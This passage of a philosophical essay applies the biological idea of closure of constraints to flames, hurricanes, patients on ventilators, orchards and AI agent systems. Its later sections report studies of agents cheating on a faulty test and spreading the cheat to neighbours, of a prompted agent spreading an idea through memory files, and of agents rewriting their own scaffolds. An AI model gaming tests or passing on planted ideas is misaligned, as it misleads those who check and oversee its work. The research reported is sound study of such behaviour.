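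The rule about maximal systems also helps with a weakness in the definition of strict closure. Suppose P and Q rebuild each other, R and S rebuild each other, and P and R also need each other. If we split the four into two pairs, each pair still satisfies the conditions for overall closure, because a member needs only one partner inside its own pair. By the literal definition, the four together are then not strictly closed, although neither pair could last without the other. Under the rule, the four count as one system, which is more sensible. Organisms may well contain many such subsets, since Montévil and Mossio say that organisms usually have several closed subsystems.

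New discoveries can still change a finding of closure. If biologists find more mutually dependent constraints, the closed system grows. If they find a later step in a process they had thought complete, a direct dependence may turn out to be indirect. A claim of closure is therefore provisional, much like other scientific claims, and it is weakest for systems that people have only begun to describe.

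### Can a system contribute to its own existence?

The second step of the argument doesn't require an effect to come before its cause, though it can sound that way. In a real animal, the heart keeps the lungs alive at one moment, the lungs keep the heart alive at the next, and so on, always forward in time. Mossio and Saborido agree that no circle exists in physical time. They say that closure appears only when we treat the heart at the first moment and the heart at a later one as the same heart, because it has a similar structure and stands in a similar relation to the lungs. The result is a circular pattern of dependences that leaves out when each one occurs.

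This causes no problem for a heart, which stays in one body, but it does for parts that help make a different organism. Semen, for example, does little to maintain the animal that produces it, so it seems to have no function on this account. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, try to avoid this result by treating parent and offspring as instances of one larger self-maintaining organization. Semen helps maintain that organization, which in turn produces more semen.

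In *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, Artiga and Martínez object that this solution brings back the theory it was meant to replace. They argue that if a donkey's semen has a function because semen helped the donkey's ancestors to reproduce, then the function depends on the past, as it does in selected-effects theories.

Mossio and Saborido reply that Artiga and Martínez have mistaken the larger organization for a lineage, which is a series of separate organisms, each of which produces the next. The larger organization is a pattern of dependence that recurs from one generation to another. A description of this pattern does not distinguish parents from offspring, just as a description of a body does not distinguish the heart on Monday from the heart on Tuesday.

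The reply shows that the two descriptions differ, but it does not fully answer the objection. Saborido and colleagues count two organisms as instances of the same organization because the later one is causally and materially connected to the earlier one. That connection is historical, so the theory still depends on the past to determine what counts as the same system. It differs from its rivals because the history does not have to involve selection. The same question arises for anything that lasts by producing successors instead of repairing itself.

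### Does a part that fails malfunction?

Even if an organism contributes to its own existence, it may not follow that its parts ought to do anything. Mossio and Bich argue that an organism must behave in certain ways to keep existing, and that these conditions of existence are therefore norms for its activity. But the same reasoning gives strange results elsewhere. A lake may dry up if the river that feeds it changes course, but nobody thinks the river has malfunctioned.

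A defender can answer that the river does not depend on the lake, whereas the heart belongs to a set whose members maintain one another. That is a real difference in how the causes are arranged, but it does not by itself establish a norm. We could define "malfunction" as a failure to make the usual contribution to a closed system, and justify the definition by its usefulness to biologists. Or we could add the premise that continuing to exist is good for the organism, which would need its own argument.

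The first option is enough for a test of self-maintenance. We can then say that a part has failed by the standard of the system's persistence, even if the part is doing what an outsider wants. This does not imply that the system should persist or that anyone has a duty to repair it.

Other critics say that the account attributes functions to things that have none. The philosopher Justin Garson imagines a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out anyone who comes to seal it. The leak prolongs itself, but that is not its function. Closure handles this case fairly easily. The hole constrains the escaping gas, but the gas does not make or restore the hole and only keeps away the people who would close it.

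In Garson's harder example, panic disorder, each attack leaves a person more anxious and so more likely to have another. Montévil and Mossio's rule about maximal systems may not exclude the disorder, even though it is part of a larger closed system, the person's body. The rule applies to constraints that depend on one another, and the body does not need the disorder. Suppose that an oversensitive alarm response teaches someone to avoid crowds, and that avoiding crowds stops the alarm response from fading. If both are constraints, they might form a small closed set that relies on the body much as a parasite does. A defender of closure could accept this and say that the avoidance has a function for the disorder but none for the patient. Closure would then apply to some things that few people would call self-maintaining beings.

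Rider, in *Closure of constraints as a theoretical model*, responds that critics such as Garson misunderstand what kind of theory this is. Scientific models simplify on purpose to cover many cases, and on this view the closure of constraints is a very general model that researchers can adapt for particular experiments. That is a good reason for biologists to keep using it despite some odd counterexamples. It is less helpful for deciding whether a particular system maintains itself, because a model can be useful in the laboratory and still give the wrong answer in a borderline case.

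Artiga (2011), in *Re-Organizing Organizational Accounts of Function*, presents the account as one that could apply to technology as well as biology. Mossio and colleagues also expected it to cover artefacts, but left the details for later. Mossio and Bich, however, think closure outside biology is highly unlikely. They knew of no clear example in non-living chemistry, apart from theoretical and computer models, and they argue that only complex chemical structures could channel energy well enough to keep a closed network going.

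That is a prediction about which materials can support closure, and it could be wrong. The definition includes only processes, constraints and time scales, and Montévil and Mossio say that a system with closure need not be an organism.

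## Flames, hurricanes and self-perpetuating agent loops

A candle flame is a simple test of whether nonliving things can have closure, because it helps to keep itself burning. Mossio and colleagues describe how the heat from burning wax vapour keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, vaporises more wax, and sets up an air current that brings in oxygen and carries off waste gases.

*Emergence Explained* describes a hurricane as a heat engine that runs on condensation instead of combustion. A difference in pressure between the sea surface and the upper atmosphere makes moist air rise. High up, the air cools and its moisture condenses, which releases heat. The heat warms the surrounding air and lowers its pressure, so more moist air rises from below.

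In both loops, the processes enable one another as defined in Brown and Vittadello's *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024). One process enables another if the second would not be happening without the first, and it does so directly if the two also interact physically for some time. In a candle, the wax would not vaporise without heat, and there would be nothing to burn without the vapour. Brown and Vittadello say that candles and tornadoes have a closure of processes, in which each process directly enables another and depends on another, but that such systems do not necessarily have closure of constraints.

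### Does a flame make a constraint?

To achieve closure of constraints, a flame would have to help maintain at least two things that channel its burning and stay unchanged while they do so. Its heat does not qualify, because the flame constantly loses heat and replaces it. The wick channels the wax, but the candle maker supplied it.

The pattern of a flow is a better candidate. In Bénard convection, billions of molecules circulate together in each cell of the pattern, and the cell determines whether they turn clockwise or anticlockwise. Mossio and colleagues therefore say that the pattern constrains the molecules that produce it. The same could be true of a hurricane's circulation, which lasts much longer than any parcel of air stays in it. But each of these patterns is only one constraint.

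A candle comes closer to closure because its flame makes a constraint, which these authors do not discuss. The rising air draws cool air past the outside of the candle, which keeps the rim solid while the wax in the middle melts. This forms a cup that holds liquid wax until the wick draws it up. The cup is a constraint that depends directly on the air current. If the air current also depended directly on the cup, the two would form a closed set. But the wax has to climb the wick, vaporise and burn before it affects the air, so that dependence is indirect. The candle therefore fails the test, but the difference between direct and indirect dependence is a narrow basis for separating a candle from a bacterium.

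### One contribution or several

The usual dividing line is organizational differentiation. Mossio and colleagues call a system differentiated if it produces distinct structures, in identifiable places, that each help maintain the whole in a different way. A cell, for example, makes both the membrane that keeps its chemicals concentrated and the DNA that serves as a template for replacing its proteins.

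In their 2009 account, flames and hurricanes have closure, but in a looser sense than Montévil and Mossio's later definition. It means only that a large-scale pattern and the small-scale activity behind it sustain each other. Flames and hurricanes lack differentiation, so their parts have no functions. A flame may contain many kinds of molecule, but they all contribute to one pattern, and that pattern helps keep the system going in only one way.

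A hurricane is harder to classify than a flame. It has a calm eye, a ring of thunderstorms around the eye and an outflow of air high above, and a meteorologist could say what each does for the storm. Mossio and colleagues could reply that these are regions of a single circulation, but whether they are again depends on how we divide up the system.

*Motility at the origin of life* (2013) challenges the dividing line with a spot that forms in a reaction-diffusion system, where chemicals react as they spread. The spot can have a tail that makes it move, and in some conditions moving helps it last. The tail has its own location and makes its own contribution. The spot can survive without the tail, but Mossio and colleagues allow a part to have a function even if the system could reorganize and carry on without it. The spot therefore seems to meet their test, although it is far simpler than a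 cell.

Researchers still disagree about whether a single self-made pattern is enough for a minimal kind of self-determination. Mossio and Bich say a system determines itself when it constrains itself so that its activity helps determine the conditions of its own existence. They call the case of dissipative structures controversial. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) take the stricter view that a flame, a vortex or a Bénard cell does not produce, repair and transform the constraints that sustain it.

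*Life as Plasmas*, also from 2026, likewise says that convection lacks closure, but claims that dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas containing grains of dust, literally has closure of constraints. The grains form helical strings that channel the flow of charged particles, and the flow creates attractions that hold the grains together. By Montévil and Mossio's definition, however, a string that maintains only itself is one constraint, so the case looks more like a Bénard cell. The paper also acknowledges that laboratory plasmas rely on an external voltage and gas supply.

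The same paper shows how hard it is to detect closure from behaviour alone. It compares simulated convection with a self-maintaining chemical pattern by measuring how well each system's own past predicts its future. The chemical pattern scored only slightly higher than convection (0.988 against 0.948), and two other measures differed in the opposite direction to the one expected. The paper therefore does not claim to have measured a difference in closure. Agent loops raise the same problem, since a loop can behave consistently for a long time without producing anything it depends on.

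### Agents left without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The system prompt told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Whenever the agent finished a response, the scaffold called the model again with the full history. The agent's last response served as a private note to itself for the next cycle. The agent could also save entries in a memory store and send messages to a human operator.

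The agents' behaviour fell into three patterns across the 18 runs:

- In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, designed an algorithm inspired by ant trails, wrote code for it and found four bugs by working through the code in its head, since it had no way to run it.
- In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its notes about itself.
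- In seven runs, including all three with Claude Opus 4.1, the agent developed philosophical ideas about its own nature.

In these runs, a line of work persists as text carries it from one cycle to the next. Each note influences the cycle in which an agent writes the next one. But the scaffold kept the full history, so the agents extended and revised their work without having to rebuild lost notes.

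The notes did not keep the loop running either. If we deleted them, the scaffold would still call the model again, and the agent could start something new. If we deleted the code that makes the next call, the agent would stop, however good its notes were. A flame contributes more to its own continuation, because the heat from burning wax ignites more wax.

Szeider also found that no agent tried to continue beyond its session or asked for more capabilities. This is weak evidence about what agents would do with more freedom, because the runs were short, the models date from 2025, and the agents could only use their memory store and message the operator.

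### Cheating that spreads

A pattern can also persist by passing from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test accepted only a wrong answer. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to that test. The 17 experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

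One experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem over several rounds and saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent in each network that cheated every time. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the round after the first cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

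Neighbours might resemble each other for other reasons, but Vaid also directly varied what agents saw. With the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, adding one accepted cheat to an agent's record of its teammates' work raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent.

The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so the cheating must have spread through visible code. The code's effect depended largely on the conversation context. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

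In the networks, agents saw only the previous round's code, so the cheating lasted only if agents kept writing new cheats, much as a flame lasts by spreading to new fuel. The cheating also needed the right conditions, since all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

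Like a pilot light, the planted cheater could restart cheating if it died out, so the network experiment cannot show whether cheating would have lasted without that agent. But cheating can start without a planted agent. In smaller teams whose instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that later saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated.

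Vaid does not test for closure, but two neighbouring cheaters come close to it if each cheats because it saw the other's cheat in the previous round. Each cheat is a piece of code that stays fixed while it influences the neighbour, and so helps to produce the neighbour's next cheat. The pair fails because producing a cheat and influencing the neighbour each take one round, and closure needs two different time scales. The two cheats also make the same contribution, so the pair has no organizational differentiation.

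### Ideas that outlast a wiped context

Saving an idea to memory can help agents avoid the timing problem. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that cause agents who adopt them to pass them on. In one experiment, they gave one member of a six-agent coding team a system prompt that promoted whale welfare and told it to spread the idea. Other agents, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, adopted the idea, started a project to preserve whale sounds and recorded it in their memory files.

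In another setting, agents met briefly, and researchers wiped their contexts between sessions. Some ideas survived because agents had written them into files with instructions to copy them onward. But a short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune to them.

In an infected agent, text in the context leads the agent to write a file, which may take many steps. After the context is wiped, the file quickly restores the text. The file and the text therefore help to produce each other, at different speeds. They might form a closed set under a literal reading of the definition, although Papadopoulos and colleagues do not apply it. But they are two copies of the same idea, and if we count them as one constraint, the closure disappears. As with the river and its bed, the result depends too much on how we list the constraints.

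Even if we counted the pair as closed, it would be unclear what benefits from it. *On the naturalisation of teleology* objects that closure of constraints does not identify who ultimately benefits. Here, the file helps the idea persist but may distract the agent from its coding task.

### Restarting, copying and rebuilding

A timer can start an agent every hour for years, whatever the agent achieves. Szeider's scaffold worked similarly, except that the end of each response triggered the next call.

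A self-perpetuating agent loop can resume after a long pause because its files remain on disk. *Life as Plasmas* treats this as a decisive difference from physical self-maintenance, since the plasma strings fall apart as soon as the flow stops. Closure does not require decay, so a loop that can pause may still have closure. But surviving a pause is not evidence of closure, because the agents do nothing during it.

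A pattern that spreads by copying can survive the loss of any one agent. But it would disappear if we deleted every visible cheat at once, unless an agent invented it again. More copies make the pattern harder to remove, but they do not maintain the models that read them or the scaffold that passes them on. The same is true of a model that copies its own weights to another computer, if others still have to keep the computer running.

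When parts rebuild one another, as in a cell, other parts replace one that is lost. To test for this in a group of agents, a researcher could delete one agent's tool and, in a separate trial, another agent's prompt, then see whether the remaining agents restored each without an operator's help. Neither Szeider nor Vaid ran such a test. The researcher would also have to show that the agent restoring the prompt relies on the tool and that the agent restoring the tool relies on the prompt, because a group could make both repairs without the two parts depending on each other.

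## Agents that write one another's prompts, tools and subagents

Suppose the company with the website replaces its single agent with a group whose members write one another's instructions and tools. The group works in rounds:

1. The planner reads a memory file and revises its own prompt to take account of it.
2. The planner writes a brief for the tool-writer and a prompt for each subagent.
3. The tool-writer follows the brief to write or repair tools, such as a program that finds broken links.
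4. The subagents use the tools to work on the site, and each writes a report.
5. The curator reads the reports and rewrites the memory file for the next round.

This group is invented, and the verdicts on it come from applying Montévil and Mossio's definition, not from a published study. Real systems come close to it. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), for example, a skill picker selects stored skills for a coding agent, a benchmark scores the agent's solution, and a skill writer records lessons that can become new skills in later rounds.

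### Drawing the dependences

Most of the candidates for closure are text files, and the rest are code. Each stays unchanged while an agent uses it, and it affects what the agent does unless the agent ignores it.

| Constraint | Depends directly on | Helps to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Memory file | Reports | Planner's prompt |
| Planner's prompt | Memory file | Brief, subagents' prompts |
| Brief | Planner's prompt | Tools |
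| Tools | Brief | Reports |
| Subagents' prompts | Planner's prompt | Reports |
| Reports | Tools, subagents' prompts | Memory file |
| Curator's instructions | Nothing in the group | Memory file |
| Tool-writer's instructions | Nothing in the group | Tools |
| Newsletter to customers | Subagents' prompts | Nothing in the group |

The first six meet both conditions for overall closure. The other three each fail one: the curator's and tool-writer's instructions help maintain the set but come from the operator, and the newsletter comes from the group but does nothing to maintain it. The six also have strict closure. Every loop among them passes through the memory file, the planner's prompt and the reports, so they cannot be split into two closed sets.

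The time scales also fit. Suppose revising the planner's prompt takes one minute and the planning it guides takes ten. This is fast dependence, because the prompt takes less time to produce than the process it guides. Suppose also that the work on the site takes an hour to produce the reports, which then guide a two-minute rewrite of the memory file. This is slow dependence. In a cell, fast dependence requires the faster process to keep running, but the planner's prompt stays the same for ten minutes without further revision because it is stored on a disk.

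The argument for closure is weakest where it counts the reports as constraints. They qualify only because the curator reads them without using them up, and that condition excludes very little in software. If we instead treated the reports as raw material that the curator turns into a memory file, the only constraint on that step would be the curator's instructions, which come from outside. The memory file would then depend only indirectly on the tools and the subagents' prompts, and the set would lose closure.

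### Deleting the parts one at a time

A removal test can check the dependences in the table with two trials. In the first, a researcher deletes an item, blocks access to backups and observes whether the rest of the group rebuilds it. In the second, the researcher leaves the item in place but stops the process that rewrites it, to see whether the item lasts without that process.

If someone deleted the website group's brief, subagent prompts or reports, the agents would replace them in the next round, because they write new ones every time. A deleted tool would be replaced once a subagent reported it missing and the planner ordered a new one. The curator could write a new memory file from the latest reports, but older lessons would be lost unless the planner's prompt still contained them. The planner could recover its own prompt only if the memory file described the planner's job. If someone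 deleted both the memory file and the planner's prompt, the loop would probably end.

If the curator's instructions were lost, nothing in the group would rebuild them. The memory file would stop changing, and the other agents would keep using its last version.

Failure to rebuild a part does not disprove closure. A body cannot regrow a heart, and a cell that lost all its ribosomes could not make more, because ribosomes contain proteins that only ribosomes can build. The second trial is more informative in such cases. If we stop a cell from making proteins, its existing proteins wear out and the cell dies, whereas the agents' files can still exist a year after we stop the agents from rewriting them.

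Successful rebuilding can also be misleading evidence that a group's parts depend on one another. A strong model can already write a link checker, so the tool-writer might replace a deleted one without any brief, in which case the tool would not depend on the brief. To test this, a researcher could delete the tool and withhold the brief in the same trial, then compare the replacement with one written from the brief. As models improve, a group may get better at rebuilding its parts while those parts depend less on one another.

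### Two verdicts on the same group

Whether the group maintains itself depends on what it means for a constraint to persist. On one reading, a constraint persists as long as its file is intact. The six constraints then still form a closed set, because the definition covers production as well as repair, and each one's current version was produced partly by another member. But the group does not maintain itself, because the loop only revises the files, which would last without it.

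On the other reading, a constraint persists only while it still works. Tools and notes may stop working when the website or its prices change, and the agents keep them working by rewriting them. If one part of the loop stops, the others gradually go out of date, so on this reading the group does maintain the six constraints.

The second reading fits the definition better, because a constraint needs causal power. But it has the awkward consequence that if the website and everything around it stopped changing, the group would have nothing left to maintain, even though its internal arrangement would be the same. A cell in constant surroundings would still have to replace its proteins, because they decay.

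### What the group does not make

The group relies on the model's weights, the scaffold, the scheduler that starts each round, the website credentials, and the computers, but it makes none of these. The operator also wrote the first version of the planner's prompt, without which the first round could not have started.

This reliance is compatible with closure, which allows any number of external constraints. The weights can even help write every file, as long as the group's own files also determine some of the features that matter. For example, an agent can get its general knowledge of how to plan from the weights and learn from the memory file that the shop's payment page fails on Sundays.

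The loop breaks when something outside the group supplies those features instead. If the scaffold replaced the planner's prompt with a fixed template before every round, or a technician restored the prompt from a backup each night, the prompt would no longer depend on the memory file. The group needs a scheduler to start each round, but the scheduler doesn't break the loop because it doesn't determine what the planner's prompt contains. An operator can also pay for the computers and repair them without breaking the loop among the files.

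### Systems that rewrite their own scaffolds

Researchers have built several systems in which agents rewrite the software that runs them. The idea is older than language models. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical "Gödel machine", a program that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so later systems test changes instead.

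Automated Design of Agentic Systems, an early system based on language models, uses one fixed agent to design others, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results to design better ones. The new agents never rewrite their designer, so production runs in one direction. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which has no fixed designer. The best agent so far takes that role and edits the full code that it runs on. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers Live-SWE-agent, which extends its own tools while working on a task.

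*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) added an archive of past versions. In each round, a fixed program picks an agent from the archive. The agent studies logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version attempts benchmark problems, and it enters the archive only if it runs and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the agents gained more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

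Four systems from 2026 change different parts of this design:

- Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes changes.
- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, let an agent learn from comparisons, either between its own attempts at different tasks or with another agent's attempt at the same task.
- Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the agents that judge the work change as well.
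- Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, introduced ELITE, which uses no task scores during the search. It tries several changes to the same agent and combines the compatible ones.

| System | What the agents rewrote | What stayed fixed | Who or what judged the changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tools, prompts, workflow | Model, archive rules, choice of parent | Coding benchmarks | SWE-bench: 20.0% to 50.0%; Polyglot: 14.2% to 30.7% |
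| Hyperagents | The same, plus the rewriting procedure | Model, tasks, evaluation, choice of parent | Comparison with human decisions on papers; robot simulations | Paper review: 0.0 to 0.710; robotics: 0.060 to 0.372 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Model, search procedure | Coding benchmarks | Polyglot: 50.8% to 93.3% |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Coding agents and reviewers | Model, scoring software, reference data | Benchmark tests and the current reviewer | DeepSWE: 82.1%, against 75.0% with a fixed evaluator |
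| ELITE | The agent's own code | Model, validity checks | Checks that the new version runs | SWE-bench Pro: 60.0% to 85.6% |

SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro, Polyglot and DeepSWE are sets of coding tasks. The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the systems used different models and tasks. The zero for Hyperagents exaggerates the improvement in paper reviewing, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format.

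These experiments measured performance, so we have to judge closure by applying the definition. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each version helps to write the next, but the parent stays intact in the archive and does not depend on its offspring. If a new version can no longer edit code, the fixed program discards it and continues from another version in the archive.

Hyperagents has a loop much like the one between the memory file and the planner's prompt. Its agents invented a persistent memory that later versions consulted. One entry recorded that accuracy at reviewing papers had fallen from 61 to 52 per cent after an earlier change went too far, and a later entry described a revised prompt meant to correct this. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also ran a version in which the rewriting procedure could not change, which resembles the second trial of the removal test. The agents in that version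 did not decay, but they improved less. Their median scores were 0.0 for paper review and 0.213 for robotics, against 0.710 and 0.372 for the full system.

In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the reviewer and the coding agents influence each other. A reviewer's grades affect which coding agents the search develops further. When a new reviewer replaces an old one, the search collects patches that the old one had accepted and uses them to help choose later reviewers. The reviewer, the coding agent and the patches might therefore form a closed set. They also change at different speeds, because each reviewer stays fixed while the search tries many coding agents. But only part of the coding agents' performance depends on the reviewer, since the search with a fixed evaluator still reached 75.0 per cent. The final decision on a new reviewer also depends largely on human-labelled data from outside the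 loop.

Ren and colleagues ran a removal test, but they removed something the agents had not made, the checks that confirm each new version still runs. Without this external constraint, self-rewriting made the agents worse, lowering the average score across three benchmarks from the starting agent's 62.7 per cent to 52.0 per cent. With the checks, the score rose to 76.1 per cent.

### Upkeep as a by-product of the job

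A critic could object that a pipeline exists to deliver what someone ordered, and that any self-maintenance is a by-product. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical cycle in which a user submits a request, the system recruits agents, and the agents do the work and report back. If such a group disbands after each delivery, it has no continuing organization to maintain.

The website group does keep something from one job to the next. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes changes that improve only the current solution from changes that persist and affect how an agent handles later tasks. Work on the newsletter is of the first kind, but revising a memory file is of the second, because the revision stays with the group.

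A collective of agents can have closure even if someone assigned it a job, because closure depends on what the parts do for one another. Yeast cells, for example, maintain themselves even though a brewer keeps them to make beer.

The objection is stronger when applied to which changes survive. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent would be less likely to become a parent if a change made it easier to maintain but lowered its benchmark score. The requirement that agents can still edit code protects upkeep only at a basic level. The conflict between upkeep and benchmark score is also harder to see with coding tasks, because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that getting better at writing poetry would not necessarily make an agent better at modifying its own code.

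ELITE accepts a new version of an agent if it still runs, without testing how well it does its job, which partly separates upkeep from output. Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine, using the same model and starting agent. The two did about equally well on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine's search. On SWE-bench Verified, ELITE rose from 64.0 to 73.3 per cent, while the Darwin Gödel Machine fell to 63.3. So rewriting can continue, and bring broader improvements, without selection for an assigned output. But ELITE's agents were still looking for ways to code better, and people had designed the checks that kept them running.

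Even closure would not give the website group an aim of its own. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat closure as a basis for biological agency, not as agency itself. If the company stopped sending work, the subagents would have nothing to report and the curator would have no reason to rewrite the memory file. The files would remain intact while idle, which weakens a possible defence that the company's requests are like food. A starving cell also stops repairing itself, but it then falls apart.

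## Life support, domestication and operator-run infrastructure

As López-Díaz and Gershenson point out, an autonomous system does not have to be isolated. A diver would die within minutes if someone cut off the air supply, but we still think of divers as maintaining themselves. Similarly, the website group would stop at once if its operator switched off the computers, but that alone doesn't show that the group fails to maintain itself. Some kinds of outside help leave a system's closure intact, and others can destroy it.

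### Three kinds of help

Outsiders can help a system in three ways:

- They can supply energy and materials, such as food for a dog or electricity for a server.
- They can hold background conditions steady, as a gardener does by heating a greenhouse.
- They can repair or replace the system's own constraints, as a mechanic does by fitting a new gearbox. We can call this external upkeep.

Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure treats three kinds of outside help differently, though it does not list them. Energy and materials are what constraints act on, so supplying them never counts against closure, however much the system needs. Steady conditions come from external constraints, which closure also allows. External upkeep is more likely to undermine closure, because each member of a closed set must depend directly on another member, and an outside repairer can take that other member's place.

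Often the repairer takes over only part of the maintenance. A surgeon may pin a broken bone, but the patient's cells then knit it together, so the bone still depends directly on them. The body neither makes nor repairs an artificial hip, so the joint is outside the closed set, although the organs around it still maintain one another. Mechanics may replace every part of a vintage car over a century, and the car can outlast most animals. It still has no closure, because no part of it helps to make any other.

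External upkeep therefore rules out closure only if it leaves no set of constraints that maintain one another. A closed set can be very small, so a system can get a lot of outside repair and still have closure.

### A patient on a ventilator

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of someone who cannot breathe unaided. It supplies oxygen and sets the rhythm of breathing but does not repair the lungs. The conclusions about this case and the bacteria below come from applying Montévil and Mossio's definition.

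Normally the diaphragm draws in air, and the brainstem times its contractions. When a ventilator does all of this work, the body still maintains the diaphragm, but the diaphragm's breathing movements no longer help maintain the body. In its breathing role, the diaphragm fails the second condition for membership and drops out of the closed set, while the heart, the liver and the other organs stay in it. The patient still has closure but would die within minutes without the ventilator, so we cannot test for closure by asking whether a system would survive without help.

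The ventilator is outside the closed set because it does not depend on the patient it keeps alive. A rock that steers rainwater towards a plant is outside the plant's closed set for the same reason. If the patient repaired the ventilator, it would depend directly on the patient's hands, the patient's organs would depend on it, and it would join the closed set. A spider's web qualifies in the same way, because the spider mends the web and the web catches the spider's food.

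Suppose machines also took over pumping the blood, filtering it and controlling its hormones, until no organ helped maintain any other. Mossio and Bich hold that multicellular organisms and their cells both have closure. Here the body would lose its closure but its cells would keep theirs, as cells growing in a laboratory dish do.

### Orchard trees and resident bacteria

Nunes-Neto, Saborido and colleagues (2016), in *Function and normativity in social-ecological systems*, studied apple growing beside a national park in Bahia, Brazil. They note that domesticated apple trees cannot reproduce by themselves. But each tree has its own closure, in which the roots, trunk and leaves depend on one another, so it maintains itself, as a sterile mule does.

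An apple variety is a harder case, because it lasts only by producing new trees. Growers usually propagate it by cutting a shoot from one tree and grafting it onto the roots of another. If we treat the variety as one organization that continues across generations, as Saborido and colleagues do with animals, the growers help rebuild it every time. But they carry out only one step. The old tree grew the shoot, and the shoot's own cells heal the joint and build the new tree, much as a patient's cells heal a pinned bone. So the variety needs growers, but they do not replace everything its parts do for one another.

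According to Nunes-Neto and colleagues, farmers regulate a tree, for example by increasing its fruit production, but must not damage the closure that keeps it alive. The researchers leave open how far farmers can adapt a tree to human purposes before the whole farm suffers.

An endosymbiont is an organism that lives inside another organism. Aphids carry bacteria called *Buchnera* inside some of their cells, where the bacteria make amino acids that are scarce in the aphid's diet of plant sap. *Buchnera* cannot live anywhere else, but it still has closure because it copies its own DNA and makes most of its own proteins. The aphid mainly supplies nutrients and a steady, sheltered environment.

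Mitochondria descend from bacteria but have lost most of their genes. The DNA in a human mitochondrion codes for only 13 proteins. The cell makes the other thousand or so, including all the proteins in the ribosomes that build those 13. Mitochondria depend on the cell for so much of their upkeep that they hardly have closure of their own. But they belong to the closed set of the whole cell, because the cell maintains them and they help maintain it by supplying most of its ATP.

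### When a helper becomes a member

A helper joins a closed system only if it depends directly on a member of the system and the system depends on it, at least indirectly. A mitochondrion meets both conditions. A ventilator that a hospital maintains contributes a great deal to the patient but does not meet the first, because it depends on the hospital rather than directly on the patient.

Nunes-Neto and colleagues find closure among the living things on the apple farm. The trees provide flowers for wild bees, the bees pollinate the flowers, and soil organisms break down the resulting fruit and other organic matter into nutrients for the trees. The researchers place farmers one level above this closed set, as its regulators. Laws and public banks are a level above the farmers, because a bank that funds one kind of agriculture changes what farmers do.

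Montévil and Mossio require direct dependence, which makes this result less secure. Flowers help to maintain a bee only after the bee has fed and digested, so the dependence looks indirect, as it did between the hunters and the cooks. The farmer's dependence is even less direct, since he or she may have to sell the apples before buying food. The trees, the bees and the farmer also each have their own closure, so the farm can be split into separate closed systems.

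The farmer mends the farm's irrigation pipes, and the pipes help grow the crop that feeds the farmer. The pipes have no closure of their own, so they cannot be split off as a separate closed system. Oddly, this means that under the definition the pipes belong to the farmer's closed system but the apple trees do not. A server also has no closure of its own, so it could become part of a group of agents if the agents repaired it themselves. At present, data centre staff do the repairs.

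### Six agents on a budget

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could support themselves on the open internet. The researchers gave six agents memory, tools, internet access and a means of payment, but no assigned task. Two agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4, a smaller model that the researchers ran locally. Every call to a model reduced the budget, and the researchers counted running out of money as death. Their account covers about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026.

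The starting balance was $600, and no agent earned enough to continue before the money ran out. Masumori and colleagues say this was because the software did not yet support long stretches of self-directed work and because the internet offers agents few ways to earn, since many services require a phone number or proof that the user is human. From 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day to keep the agents going. The first income came around day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a short book that an agent called sami had compiled from its essays. That was equal to eight hours of the allowance.

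The agents did more for their own files than for their finances. Background processes organized their experiences into a network of linked memories. The agents also rewrote the files that described who they were and how they should act, and the scaffold loaded these files whenever it woke them. Masumori and colleagues call this a "limited but operational self-reconstructive loop" but claim neither closure nor autopoiesis. The loop resembles the one between the website group's memory file and the planner's prompt, so it might count as a small closed set under the definition, even though the agents could not cover their own costs.

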